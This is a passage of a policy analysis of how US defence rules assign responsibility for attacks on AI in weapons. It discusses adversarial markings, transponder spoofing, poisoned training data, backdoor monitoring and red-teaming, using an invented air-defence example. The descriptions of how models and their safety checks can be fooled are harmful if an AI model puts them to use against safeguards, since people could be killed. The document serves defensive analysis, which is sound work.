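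The office also lacks staff for some of this work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The division that helps teach the department's Responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled as of February 2026, and the auditors thought the rest were unlikely to be filled. The directive on autonomy relies on the Responsible AI strategy to define "robust AI", so program staff have few people to ask about what the term requires.

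Alissa Czyz, who led the review, told reporters that the 2021 guidelines were "a memo" and not a department instruction. The directive on autonomy has more authority and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the strategy. The directive does not cover a model that only processes surveillance images, so its developers may have only the memo to follow.

Responsibilities could shift again. A 30 September memorandum from Hegseth gave a small office for unmanned systems a central role in coordinating autonomy across the military. According to the National Law Review, it may become the main influence on policy and testing priorities for autonomous systems over the next few years. A Senate proposal would create a command for these systems with its own authority over operational testing, so the organisation that most wanted the weapons would also test whether an enemy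 could fool them.

### Duties and gaps

None of the rules expressly names an official who must accept the risk that an attack on a model will kill someone. A program can combine the rules to assign that responsibility. It would treat resistance to attack as a requirement under the directive on autonomy, enter the panel as a cause in the hazard tracking system, and have an official accept the risk under MIL-STD-882E. Each step is reasonable, but a program manager in a hurry could skip the second. The rules also don't seem to explicitly require a security engineer who finds such a panel to tell the safety engineers.

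In the table, "possible" means that general wording could cover the attack, although the rule does not name it.

| Rule | Trigger | Responsible official | Patches | Spoofing | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | A hazard in a system | Program manager, or someone more senior for Serious and High risks | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| DoDD 3000.09 | A weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | Heads of the military departments, defence agencies and Special Operations Command | Covered as adversarial attacks | Named | Covered if it came through the supply chain |
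| DoDI 5000.83 | A threat to a program | Lead systems engineer | Possible | Possible | Covered as compromised software |
| DoDI 8510.01 and the AI tailoring guide | A system that needs authority to operate | Authorizing official | Depends on the controls | Depends on the controls | Depends on the controls |
| DoDM 5000.101 | Operational testing of AI | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Depends on the test plan | Depends on the test plan | Depends on the test plan |
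| NSPM-11 | AI used for national security | Secretary of War, with the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency | Possible | Possible | Covered by protection of data pipelines |
| Section 1512 | AI used by the department | Secretary of Defense | Possible | Possible | Possible, as a supply chain attack |
| Incident-reporting proposal | An incident, or a weakness someone has found | An official the secretary would choose | Covered if it affects safety or the mission | The same | The same |
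| **No rule expressly covers** | Acceptance of the risk that an attack on a model will kill someone | Nobody named | Gap | Gap | Gap |

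## What have programs and safety offices done in practice?

No rule names an official who must accept the risk of an attack on a model, so safety offices have had to decide for themselves how much of the problem is their responsibility. Programs seldom publish their hazard tracking systems or protection plans, so the public evidence of these decisions is mostly research papers, conference briefings and a study of Air Force testing. Much of it describes how an office might analyse a model, which is weaker evidence than a record of a program actually doing it.

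### Thieves, look-alikes and bad actors

The Navy's weapon safety community tried out its methods on an invented system. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) had funding from the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which was developing policy and tools for assessing AI in weapons. The system is a pair of robots that carry packages through a town. Each robot steers by satellite navigation until it nears the recipient, when an image-recognition model takes over and looks for the recipient's side profile. The packages are hazardous and valuable, so delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap.

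The model also has to avoid people who try to steal the package. Nagy and Sivapragasam write that in a traditional system, theft "would be considered a security issue and not a safety issue". Their team treated it as a safety concern anyway so that they could investigate the model. That reason is more about convenience than principle, but the safety method seems to have worked well enough for a hostile person. A dangerous package ends up in the wrong hands whether the robot makes a mistake or a thief outwits it.

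The town in the scenario contains people who look very similar to the recipient from the side, but they are there by chance, like the rain and the traffic. The scenario does not include a thief who fools the model, although one could exploit the same weakness by dressing up as the recipient.

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command certifies equipment as safe for soldiers to use. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes how that office wants to handle software with AI in it. One slide lists the stakeholders in a planned reconnaissance aircraft's missions, including commanders, aircrew, ground troops and noncombatants. According to a note beside the list, bad actors "are not listed as stakeholders", even if they exploit cyber vulnerabilities.

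That note follows from the method's definition of a stakeholder as a person whose losses the analysis tries to prevent. The Army does not want to protect the enemy from losses, but the engineers still study the enemy as part of the situation rather than leaving attacks to somebody else. Mutuel includes threats in diagrams of the systems under analysis, next to friendly forces and noncombatants.

The Army office describes "traditional swimlanes" in which survivability specialists deal with threats and cybersecurity staff deal with cybersecurity controls. It wants to supplement that arrangement with system-theoretic process analysis, which starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. According to Mutuel, safety, cyber, software and human-factors specialists can do this analysis together. The briefing does not mention adversarial inputs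 or poisoned data. A joint team would presumably consider both as possible causes of a bad command, but that depends on which specialists are on the team.

### Fooled models as hazards

Kroll and Berzins (2022) address adversarial inputs more explicitly in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report prepared for a naval aviation centre. Their hazard analysis includes adversarial examples, which they call "a risk in and of themselves" because an adversary may choose them to make a system fail. They add that these examples may also be an inevitable result of how AI systems represent their inputs.

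Kroll and Berzins also point out that adversarial examples can get past a common safety measure, which is to restrict a model to conditions like those in which its developers tested it or to filter out unfamiliar inputs. An adversarial example may be very close to an input the model handles well, so it can pass the filter and cause an error within the approved limits. Keeping a weapon out of fog and darkness, for example, does little to protect it against an attack in clear daylight.

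Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, puts attacks among the causes of accidents even more plainly. Green, from the Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, was giving his own views at a conference, where he showed a list of causal factors compiled by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. The factors that arise after a system enters service include operator error, inaccurate predictions and "Adversarial attacks", with hacking, deception and false data as examples of attacks. MIL-STD-882E also uses the term "causal factor", so an engineer who adopted the list would record an attack in the same way as a worn switch.

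Other slides in the briefing are less clear. One gives "Compromised by an adversary (Cybersecurity)" as a way an AI system can fail, alongside a list of mishaps such as crashes and explosions. The word in brackets may mean that cybersecurity staff should deal with the problem, or may just describe the failure. Another slide puts security under "Other Issues Related to Safety", with privacy and fairness. Green therefore treats an attack as a cause of mishaps, a type of failure and a related issue. A contractor who has thought about the question less than he has will probably be unsure how to classify an attack.

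### Corrupted data, with and without a culprit

Kroll and Berzins also discuss data poisoning in their hazard analysis, but under security. They describe it as "an example of a violation of data integrity", a standard concern of information security. They write that good tools exist for protecting data integrity, but that organisations use them less widely and less effectively than tools for keeping data secret. Altering data also leaves less evidence than stealing it, so how far intruders have corrupted AI systems is largely unknown.

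Kroll and Berzins think a program has options between absolute protection and guesswork. Researchers have developed ways to measure how far a poisoner could change a model's behaviour, and a program could use the result in a safety argument. But those measures rest on assumptions that need to be justified, so Kroll and Berzins still advise a complete assessment of the risk to data integrity. Their discussion of poisoning leaves open whether safety or security staff should do that assessment.

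Other safety specialists mention bad data without asking who made them bad. Green lists "Corruption in the training data sets" beside mislabelled data and poor collection methods. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend that engineers examine every message, database query or other interface that feeds a model, and ask six questions about what would happen if it were corrupt:

1. Would the model need additional training to cope?
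2. Would the training data have to be more complex, or come from different sources?
3. Should the possible corruption affect the choice of algorithm?
4. Would the team need many more training examples?
5. Would it be hard to find or create those examples?
6. Is the team confident that the examples represent the real effects of the corruption?

A team could eventually answer yes to the last question for a failing data link, because engineers can record how the link fails and reproduce it. But an enemy can invent a form of corruption that nobody has recorded. The questions help an engineer find the right interface, but they are written as if corruption happens by accident.

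A student project that Johnson supervised comes closest to the case of the invented air base. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) examines AI that helps operators defend against aircraft and missiles. In a scenario about a ship defending itself, the students traced how problems with training data could lead to an attack on someone who was not hostile. They warn in their summary that the data might be "faulty, old, or meaningless". That warning would cover poisoned data, but it doesn't distinguish sabotage from carelessness.

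Cruz and colleagues rated their hazards with a civilian risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on which the Pentagon modeled its own cybersecurity process. Using this security method to rate safety hazards let them compare problems as different as bad data and an operator's distrust of the machine. But the students' three levels of risk (low, moderate and high) do not match the four in MIL-STD-882E, so a program manager could not tell from their ratings whose signature was needed.

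### Giving the model less control

The Navy paper's most practical advice to designers is to put independent safeguards between the model and any potentially catastrophic result. This moves the software into control category 3 and changes its software criticality index from 1 to 2. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend this because they think it would probably be impossible to do all the work that index 1 requires, including code analysis, on a trained model.

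A program following this advice would first establish whether the function needs machine learning or whether conventional code would do. If it needs machine learning, the engineers would document whether a person, or ordinary hardware or software, could check the model's output. If no check is possible, they would record the model's weaknesses, the source of its training data and whether an outside party will review them.

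An independent check can stop a wrong label from causing a death, even if an enemy caused the error. It is probably the Navy paper's most useful protection against attacks, although it is meant for software that nobody can fully analyse. A drawback is that a program that moves down to index 2 has less work to do and may never find out how easily an enemy can fool its model. The check must also remain independent under attack, because a second camera running the same model would help little against a pattern designed for that model.

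Relying on a person also has problems, because people can stop taking alarms seriously when there are too many. Kroll and Berzins cite a 2009 train collision in Washington that killed nine people. An alarm had warned dispatchers of a faulty track circuit, but they were receiving about 8,000 such alarms a week and did not treat it as unusual. An enemy could deliberately cause the same fatigue by triggering harmless false alarms.

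### The revision of MIL-STD-882E

Safety officials have known for years that the standard needs better guidance on AI. Green reports that the headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command drafted a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. The cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software assurance process and defined some tasks for contractors. The drafters also planned to include an AI criticality index, a counterpart to the existing index for software, but had not finished it.

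A month after the 2023 amendment on civilian harm, the department's standardization officials decided to set up the joint working group on the standard. By October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega, a technical group led by the Air Force and Navy had found 62 gaps in the standard, ranked them and suggested corrections. The working group had scheduled six meetings between August and October to review them.

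DeLuca and Vega give the number of gaps but do not list them, so it is unclear whether the missing link to security is one. There are some weak signs that it was not a priority:

- The working group's organisation chart includes the military services, the Missile Defense Agency and specialists in explosives, human factors, weapon safety, software and AI, but no security office.
- The possible updates that Green listed in 2023 were an improved functional hazard analysis, level-of-rigor tasks for AI, a plan for managing safety data, a handbook on machine learning and changes to other hazard analysis tasks.
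- Mutuel marks two subjects specifically for 882F, civilian harm and AI.

This could still change. New level-of-rigor tasks for AI could easily include attack tests, and one of the offices chairing the working group belongs to the under secretary who also oversees program protection.

The group could still recommend cancelling the military standard, and had drafted a request asking outside standards bodies whether they could write a suitable standard, revise an existing one or add an annex for the department. If the group recommended keeping the military standard and the Defense Standardization Council agreed, the Air Force would write 882F in stages and then decide what to put in 882G, so a difficult subject such as security could slip to the later edition. It is unclear whether the council agreed or how far the revision had got by 2026.

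Mutuel argues that technology is moving too fast for the department's deliberate process of updating its rules, so local initiatives are needed. The Army's Aviation and Missile Command had begun to revise its own software safety regulation and planned to adapt each step for AI, from setting the level of rigor to assessing problem reports. This may produce usable guidance sooner, but an Army helicopter and a Navy missile with the same weakness could be treated differently until there is a common standard.

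### Who should test for attacks?

Air Force leaders asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study how the service tests AI. The resulting report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), recommends setting up a permanent red-team activity for AI, then testing systems against the threats it uncovers. Its chapter on attacks, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), divides the work among three groups. Cyber defenders keep enemies away from the data and the model, red teams look for new ways to attack, and the test organisation is "responsible for uncovering attacks and environmental situations that generally degrade performance".

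That last phrase covers both enemies and bad weather. The committee's definition of "AI corruption" is similarly broad and includes "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of data, hardware or software. Its examples range from a break-in to heavy rain that distorts what a sensor receives. A tester using this definition would not have to establish anyone's intent before reporting that a model had failed.

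The word "generally" is a weakness, though. The committee explains that existing tests can reveal an attack if it pushes the model's performance below the required range. A rare error that an enemy can cause at will may barely change the average, so testers would have to try to make the model mislabel friendly vehicles and count those errors separately.

The committee considers it "intractable" to test a model against every possible backdoor trigger. For backdoors that degrade performance, it suggests a monitor that tracks the AI's performance during operation and acts if it drops. Testers would simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure, which they could do without knowing the real trigger. For a weapon, they would also need to check that the monitor reacts before the weapon fires, since a single wrong shot may happen before a drop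 in performance is detectable.

The committee concludes that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. But the committee acknowledges in the same chapter that an attacker could design an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it, or manipulate the surroundings without touching the system. It recommends that red teams study two enemies, one who breaks into the network and one who stays outside and uses camouflage, concealment and denial, which require no access that a cyber defender could block.

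The three groups do not include safety engineers. If a red team found a pattern that made a weapon fire on its own side, the testers could confirm it and the cyber defenders could look for a way to stop it, but someone would still have to take the finding to an official who could accept or refuse the risk. The National Academies also found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the department-wide changes needed in AI testing. They recommended a senior "champion" with that authority.

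The committee's account of actual practice was much less encouraging than these recommendations. It found that Air Force projects had tested AI with ad hoc methods, although most of the projects it reviewed followed sound commercial practice. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the study, quotes a speaker who told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

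In 2023 the committee found that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had not published formal guidance on testing AI. That finding is out of date, because the director's manual on the subject followed in December 2024. The manual gives instructions for testing, but only test results could establish how often attacks on a particular weapon succeeded. The Government Accountability Office's 2026 findings on Responsible AI staffing do not show how well anyone tested a weapon against attacks either.

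### Is there a program with a public record?

Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to apply AI to military imagery, is the best-known candidate. The National Academies use it as a case study in the need for rigorous testing and for retraining when conditions change. But the way it entered service makes it a poor guide to who owns a risk. As of 2023, the Air Force had not bought modern AI through the standard process for a major program. The National Academies committee reports that Maven's capabilities were added, outside the traditional acquisition process, to systems already in the field, such as the network the Air Force uses to process intelligence. The points at which a program would record a hazard and obtain a signature may therefore not have applied in the usual way.

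The Army's Future Vertical Lift, a family of new aircraft and related systems, comes closest to being a program in which safety staff tried a joint method. Mutuel reports that the analysis identified missing interfaces and produced test cases that covered several disciplines. However, the Army cancelled the reconnaissance aircraft used as the example in February 2024, and the briefing does not name anyone who accepted the risk that a model could be fooled.

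Green gives the example of G-BOSS, a mobile surveillance system that uses machine learning to detect people and vehicles and track them from frame to frame. An enemy would have reason to hide from it. His slide describes the equipment and its purpose, but not its hazards or who is responsible for them.

None of these three examples shows who owned the risk of an attack on the model, which limits what anyone can conclude from the papers and briefings. A specialist who lists attacks as causal factors has shown that the safety method can include them, but not that a program manager has ever formally accepted the risk of one. A program may also have dealt with the problem thoroughly and kept the details secret, because a published list of what fools a weapon would help an enemy.

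Good methods alone may not change practice. In a table of people with an interest in AI safety, Nagy and Sivapragasam describe the typical program manager as "Pressured to meet military requirement; accepts safety risk". The soldier or sailor who uses the weapon assumes that it is safe. To find out whether programs treat attacks differently, an investigator would need a hazard record that names an attack as a cause, the results of the tests that followed, and the name of the official who accepted the remaining risk.

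## Can one analysis cover both accident and attack?

Engineers outside weapons programs have developed several ways to analyse accidents and attacks together, which merge the two disciplines to different degrees. In STPA-Sec, a single team looks for both accidental and deliberate causes. In a security-informed safety case, engineers keep their safety argument and add the security claims it depends on. In civil aviation, safety and security engineers follow separate processes and exchange results. The invented air base, where a recogniser labels approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile and an operator approves each launch, shows what each approach could add.

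### STPA-Sec

The Army's aviation safety office wants to use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on software that contains AI. Young and Leveson extended that method to deliberate attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, describe its main steps. At the air base they would go roughly as follows:

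1. The analysts list the losses that nobody will accept, such as the death of a friendly aircrew or the destruction of the base.
2. They identify dangerous states that could lead to those losses, such as a missile in flight towards a friendly aircraft.
3. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. It includes the sensors, the recogniser, the operator and the launcher, and should also include the contractor who retrains the recogniser.
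4. They look for unsafe control actions. Launching at a friendly aircraft is one, and so is failing to launch at a bomber or launching too late.
5. They work out how an error or an attack could produce each unsafe action.

Intent makes no difference until the fifth step, when the analysts use guide words, short prompts that remind them of possible causes. Three of the security prompts fit the air base well. "Tampered feedback" should make an analyst think of a false transponder signal, "injection of manipulated control algorithm" of a poisoned recogniser, and "intentional congestion of feedback path" of jamming the radio a pilot might use to warn the base.

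Pereira, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *A STAMP-based ontology approach to support safety and security analyses*, consider both error and attack in their analysis of a portable device that pilots and maintenance staff use to update an aircraft's databases and firmware over a wireless link. In one scenario, the pilot starts an update without verifying that the database is correct. In another, the pilot doesn't know that malicious software has altered the database. An automatic integrity check before each update would probably help in both.

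Starting from losses also keeps the work manageable, because the few losses an air base must avoid are easier to list than the countless attacks an enemy could try. The analysts can do all five steps without estimating how likely an attack is.

Anyone who adopts STPA-Sec also takes a position on what counts as a mishap. In conference slides, Leveson (2019) defines a mishap as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, credits the definition to MIL-STD-882, and adds that it includes intentional losses. The standard's current edition refers to "unintentional" harm, so it is less clear that intentional losses count. A program could still use the method to find causes and postpone the argument about definitions.

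STPA-Sec has two gaps that matter for a recogniser. It lists scenarios without ranking them, so the program still has to rate the risk some other way. It can also miss weaknesses that do not lead directly to an unsafe command. Torkildson and colleagues give poor encryption of stored data as an example. At the air base, that data might include the recogniser itself. Copying it would not directly cause a missile launch, but an enemy with a copy can design much better attacks.

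### Security claims in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains one common structure. Engineers start with a top claim and divide it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. If a step relies on an assumption that needs its own justification, they record it as a side-claim.

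In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud considered how security might affect an existing safety case. Their slogan was "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Britain's National Protective Security Authority repeats it in its own document, also titled *Security-Informed Safety*, which calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the impact of security.

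For the air base, the top claim might be that the system will not shoot down a friendly aircraft more often than some agreed rate. Below it would be sub-claims about the recogniser's error rate and how many of those errors the operator catches. Test results would support both, but only with the help of at least three side-claims:

- The test images resemble what the camera will see in service.
- Nobody has tampered with the training data.
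- The recogniser and the operator do not make the same mistake for the same reason.

A safety engineer might consider all three assumptions reasonable, while a security engineer reading the same page would ask how an enemy could make each one false. The security engineer would soon think of a deceptive marking, poisoned data, and a false signal that reaches both the recogniser and the operator's display. The method's main advantage over a hazard list is that it shows the assumptions behind a probability, which have no obvious place in a list.

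In the later form of the method, Bloomfield (2024) also adds "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, to the claims, arguments and evidence. He suggests that reviewers ask how confident they are in a claim and how it affects the decision. If nobody has tested the recogniser against attacks, for example, that gap is a defeater for the claim about its error rate.

The method takes a lot of skill. In *Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases*, Netkachova, Müller and colleagues worked through an example for a gateway that controls the flow of data between two security domains. But as late as March 2025, the SCSC, a British safety engineers' group, described a shortage of advice on how to structure a combined argument, which its guidance *Security Informed Safety* was meant to remedy. People who write a safety case can also be persuaded by it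 too easily, because they set out to show that the system is safe.

### Separate processes in civil aviation

Civil aircraft makers have long-established guidance for safety assessment and a newer pair of documents for security. The main one is published as DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. Broadly, the safety engineers say which failures would be catastrophic, and the security engineers look for ways an attacker could cause them. The security engineers then report their findings, and the safety engineers check whether the proposed protections create new failures. They repeat this exchange as the design becomes more detailed and again before the authorities certify the aircraft.

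This arrangement would be the easiest for a weapons program to copy, because the program already has both offices and each can keep its own methods without learning the other's. Its success depends on when the offices exchange information. Pereira and colleagues observe that engineers usually assess safety while the aircraft is still a concept, but assess security only once there is an initial architecture. A late security finding can then force an expensive redesign. At the air base, the program might have bought its equipment before a security engineer noticed that the recogniser and the launch safeguard relied on the same radio signal.

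The aviation process also concerns unauthorised electronic interaction with an aircraft. A false signal or an altered file fits that description, but a painted marking does not, so a weapons program would have to widen the process's scope before adopting it.

### British and American frameworks for military AI

British defence contractors already have to support the claim that a system is safe with a written safety case, under Defence Standard 00-056. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers ethics, safety and security in one policy, and senior officers in the main defence organisations answer for the responsible use of AI. The safety case would therefore be an obvious place for a British program manager to include attacks on a recogniser, but it is less clear that anyone would have to include them. A senior officer overseeing a whole organisation's AI is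 also unlikely to know about one deceptive marking.

The closest American counterpart is a proposal by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for programs to build a single assurance case covering safety, security, performance and law. The case's top claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

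The work has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system and its likely misuse, write the claims, and agree on what evidence would support them and who will review it. In the second, they test, fix and retest until the right people accept the case. In the third, once the system is in service, they monitor it, control retraining, and reassess it at intervals and after major changes.

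Their example of why this is needed closely matches the gap between the turret's two teams. Penetration testers find the system acceptable after checking the application for familiar weaknesses, but they never try altered inputs. A safety board also finds it acceptable after confirming that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable, but doesn't realise that an adversarial patch could make the robot move dangerously.

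Kapusta and colleagues also changed MIL-STD-882E's problematic definition of a mishap. They define a mishap as any event that results in harm, and harm as an undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or the mission. They describe the change as replacing the standard's list of harms with one word, but it also removed the word "unintentional". Under their wording, it's a mishap if an enemy tricks the air base into shooting down a friendly aircraft, or if the base misses a bomber. They describe adversarial threats as an external cause of risk to consider when identifying and assessing risks.

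The proposal is weaker on responsibility because it leaves each organisation to assign roles, choose a risk assessment method and set the level of acceptable risk. Part of its appeal is that programs could reuse the safety and cybersecurity evidence they already produce, but a program with no attack tests has nothing to reuse. Kapusta and colleagues concede that programs would need more detail to apply the framework, and they report no trial of it.

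### Does joint analysis find more?

One analysis may well be able to cover both accident and attack, but the published evidence is limited. Most of the experiments compare one joint method with another, so they cannot show whether a joint team works better than two separate teams.

Torkildson and colleagues (2018) applied three joint safety and security methods to the same three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. The first was STPA with STPA-Sec. In the second, FMVEA, analysts go through the components one at a time and list how each could fail or come under attack. In the third, CHASSIS, they start from descriptions of how people use the ship and work out how that use could go wrong or how someone could abuse it.

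FMVEA mostly found failures of single components, such as a lost connection. STPA found more problems in the interactions between parts, and CHASSIS found problems in the order of operations. The more productive methods also took longer. The analysts spent 30 hours just drawing the control structure for STPA, and the recorded hours for CHASSIS add up to 82.5. They cautioned against comparing the hours directly, because the methods start from different information. They also used the methods one after another, so what they learned about the ship from FMVEA may have helped them with the other two.

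A follow-up has clearer numbers. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, returned to the same ship and added a security technique to STPA-Sec, trying five in all:

| Technique added to STPA-Sec | New threats found |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram, which maps where information travels | 5 |
| Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse the system | 2 |
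| Attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into steps | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Model of social and technical dependencies | 0 |

So a joint method led by safety engineers missed threats that an ordinary security technique could find. This is evidence for bringing in security specialists and against assuming that STPA-Sec can replace them. However, most of the five threats from the data flow diagram concerned missing encryption, which is unrelated to a marking that fools a camera.

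The same researchers also tried analysing security before safety. They reported finding more safety risks this way, and listed four kinds of communication that needed protection, including messages from the ship's cameras. But they had already analysed the ship once with safety first, and they used the data flow diagram only in the second attempt. Either could explain the additional risks just as well as the change in order.

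Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, avoided one of these problems by using two independent teams, so that neither analysis influenced the other. They compared two more joint methods on a conceptual autonomous ship, recommended combining them, and noted that few studies had compared such methods empirically. The Army's joint analysis of a reconnaissance aircraft revealed missing interfaces, but there was no separate analysis of the same aircraft to compare it with.

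A fair test would give a joint team and two separate teams the same weapon and the same number of hours, then count how many planted weaknesses each found. The test would need to include a learned component. Torkildson and colleagues thought none of their three methods would be enough for a system that learns, because analysts can't easily inspect its workings and its behaviour may change.

For now, the case for joint analysis rests mainly on reasoning about what two separate teams could miss.

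### One hazard record for the air base

A program can start analyzing accidents and attacks together using existing methods. If the contract includes Task 106 of MIL-STD-882E, the contractor must keep a detailed record of each hazard, with fields specified by the Department of Defense. The entries below are invented, as is the air base. In a risk assessment code, the number gives the severity and the letter gives the probability, so 1D means Catastrophic and Remote.

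| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The recogniser may label a friendly aircraft hostile while missiles are ready |
| System and subsystem | Air base defence; aircraft recogniser |
| Applicability | Recogniser version 4, launcher software release 2 |
| Requirements references | Resistance to adversarial attacks and spoofing (DoDD 3000.09) |
| System mode | Armed, with an operator approving each launch |
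| Causal factors | Ordinary recognition error; deceptive marking; spoofed transponder; poisoned training data |
| Effects | The operator sees a false hostile label and may approve a launch |
| Mishap | A missile destroys a friendly aircraft and kills its crew |
| Initial risk | 1D (Serious) with no attack; 1B (High) assuming one attack |
| Target risk | 1D (Serious) assuming one attack |
| Event risk | Eliminated for flight trials with no missiles loaded |
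| Mitigation measures | One set for each causal factor, tied to a software version |
| Hazard status | Open |
| Verification and validation | One method for each causal factor |
| Action person and organisation | System safety lead, program office |
| Risk acceptance | None yet; needs the program executive officer if the risk falls to Serious, or the component acquisition executive if it stays High |
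| Hazard management log | First entry, then every retraining and every new attack report |

A standard record would have one initial rating, but this one has two, one with an attack and one without. The tidiest way to require the additional rating would be through the contract, which can specify extra data elements for the tracking system.

Each hostile cause then needs its own owner, mitigation and test:

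| Causal factor | Owner | Mitigation and its place in the order of precedence | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marking on a friendly aircraft | Recogniser engineer | Design change: add a heat camera, and require both images to support a hostile label | A red team designs markings against both cameras and compares them with plain patches of the same size |
| Spoofed transponder | Sensor engineer | Engineered feature: block launches into the return corridors, using the base's own radar | Testers force a hostile label and transmit false signals to see whether the block holds |
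| Poisoned training data | Program protection lead | Design change: require two models, trained on separately sourced data, to agree on a hostile label | Testers poison one data set with a known trigger and check that the models disagree |

The marking is probably the least practical of the three for an enemy, who would have to get it onto a friendly aircraft. It still belongs in the record, partly because a squadron could cause the same error by adopting a new badge. The test for poisoned data would miss a weakness common to both models, which could arise, for instance, if their developers had started from the same public model.

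The usual security defences against poisoning, such as vetting suppliers, most resemble procedures in the safety standard's order of precedence, and procedures should not be the only protection against a Catastrophic mishap. Putting poisoned data in a hazard record would therefore push the program to limit what a poisoned model can do, which a protection plan might not require.

The program should also consider removing the hazard altogether by keeping the recogniser's label out of the launch decision and using it only to point a camera. The commander should decide whether the base could still defend itself against a fast attack, and someone should write down the answer.

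### A check that uses no learning

The launch block in the table is ordinary code. It compares an aircraft's radar track with the corridors that returning aircraft use, and stops a launch if the track is inside one. It does not learn from images, so neither a marking nor poisoned training data can change how it works.

Suppose it fails to stop 2% of mistaken launches, perhaps because a damaged aircraft has strayed outside its corridor. The earlier arithmetic gave a 0.0005 chance of an accidental shootdown over the system's life and a further 0.03 if an enemy makes one attempt. The check cuts both to a fiftieth:

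0.0005 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.00061

The check therefore lowers the rating with an attack from High to Serious, but only if the attack doesn't affect the check. A cheaper design might block a launch when the aircraft's transponder gives a friendly reply. If the recogniser also uses the transponder, an enemy who drowns out the genuine reply with a false one could both cause the hostile label and remove the block.

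| Situation | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0005 (Serious) | 0.00001 (Serious) |
| One attack that does not affect the check | 0.0305 (High) | 0.00061 (Serious) |
| One attack whose signal also defeats the check | 0.0305 (High) | 0.03001 (High) |

In the last case, the check still helps prevent accidents but does not protect against the attack. The rating returns to High if the check misses more than about 3.3% of the launches that an attack causes, so even an enemy who defeats it only occasionally could matter. Using radar is better, but an enemy who can also deceive the radar would defeat that check.

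The same problem arises in civilian vehicles. The University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety* points out that the parts of a vehicle that use no machine learning are still open to attack. An attacker who sends false data to the planner that sets the speed could make the vehicle hit obstacles its laser sensor has already detected. They could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

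An attacker can turn the brake, a safety device, into a danger, and the launch block has the same weakness. The block would also prevent a launch against an enemy bomber that flies down a return corridor or, in the cheaper design, imitates a friendly reply. The hazard record above covers only friendly aircraft, so it would show an improvement even though the base had become easier to bomb. Analysts using STPA-Sec should notice this because they also list failing to launch as an unsafe action.

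Security measures can themselves cause accidents. If the base changes its identification codes every day to keep them from the enemy, a pilot who took off with yesterday's code may look hostile on the way home. Locking the operator's screen after a few idle minutes keeps intruders out, but it could delay the operator in cancelling a launch.

Such conflicts may still go unnoticed after the disciplines are merged. Torkildson and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Eames and Moffett, who feared that a unified approach might hide the conflicts it was supposed to resolve. A joint team that wants agreement may write one vague requirement, such as "the system shall identify aircraft reliably", and never discover that its members disagree about what to do when a code is out of date. It would be safer for each side to write its own requirements first and then for both to go through them together.

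### Secrecy, updates and expertise

Much of what the government knows about enemy capabilities is classified, but a hazard tracking system has to be open to both the contractor and the government. A safety engineer without the right clearance could rate a risk without knowing the most important fact about it. The Department of Defense allows controls on access to the data, so the program could put the sensitive part in a restricted annex. The main record might give only the strength of the false signal that designers must assume, and leave out which country has the transmitter and how anyone found out. This won't work if the capability itself is secret, in which case a cleared engineer has to rate the risk and the official who accepts it needs to see the annex.

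Updates are harder to cover in one analysis. A security engineer who learns of a new attack wants to change the software immediately, but the safety engineers tested a particular version and an official accepted its risk. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, say that cyber issues bring enormous changes to engineering's traditional "tempo". Waiting six months for a full safety review leaves friendly aircrews exposed to a known attack, but a hurried retraining might stop the attack and make the recogniser worse in fog.

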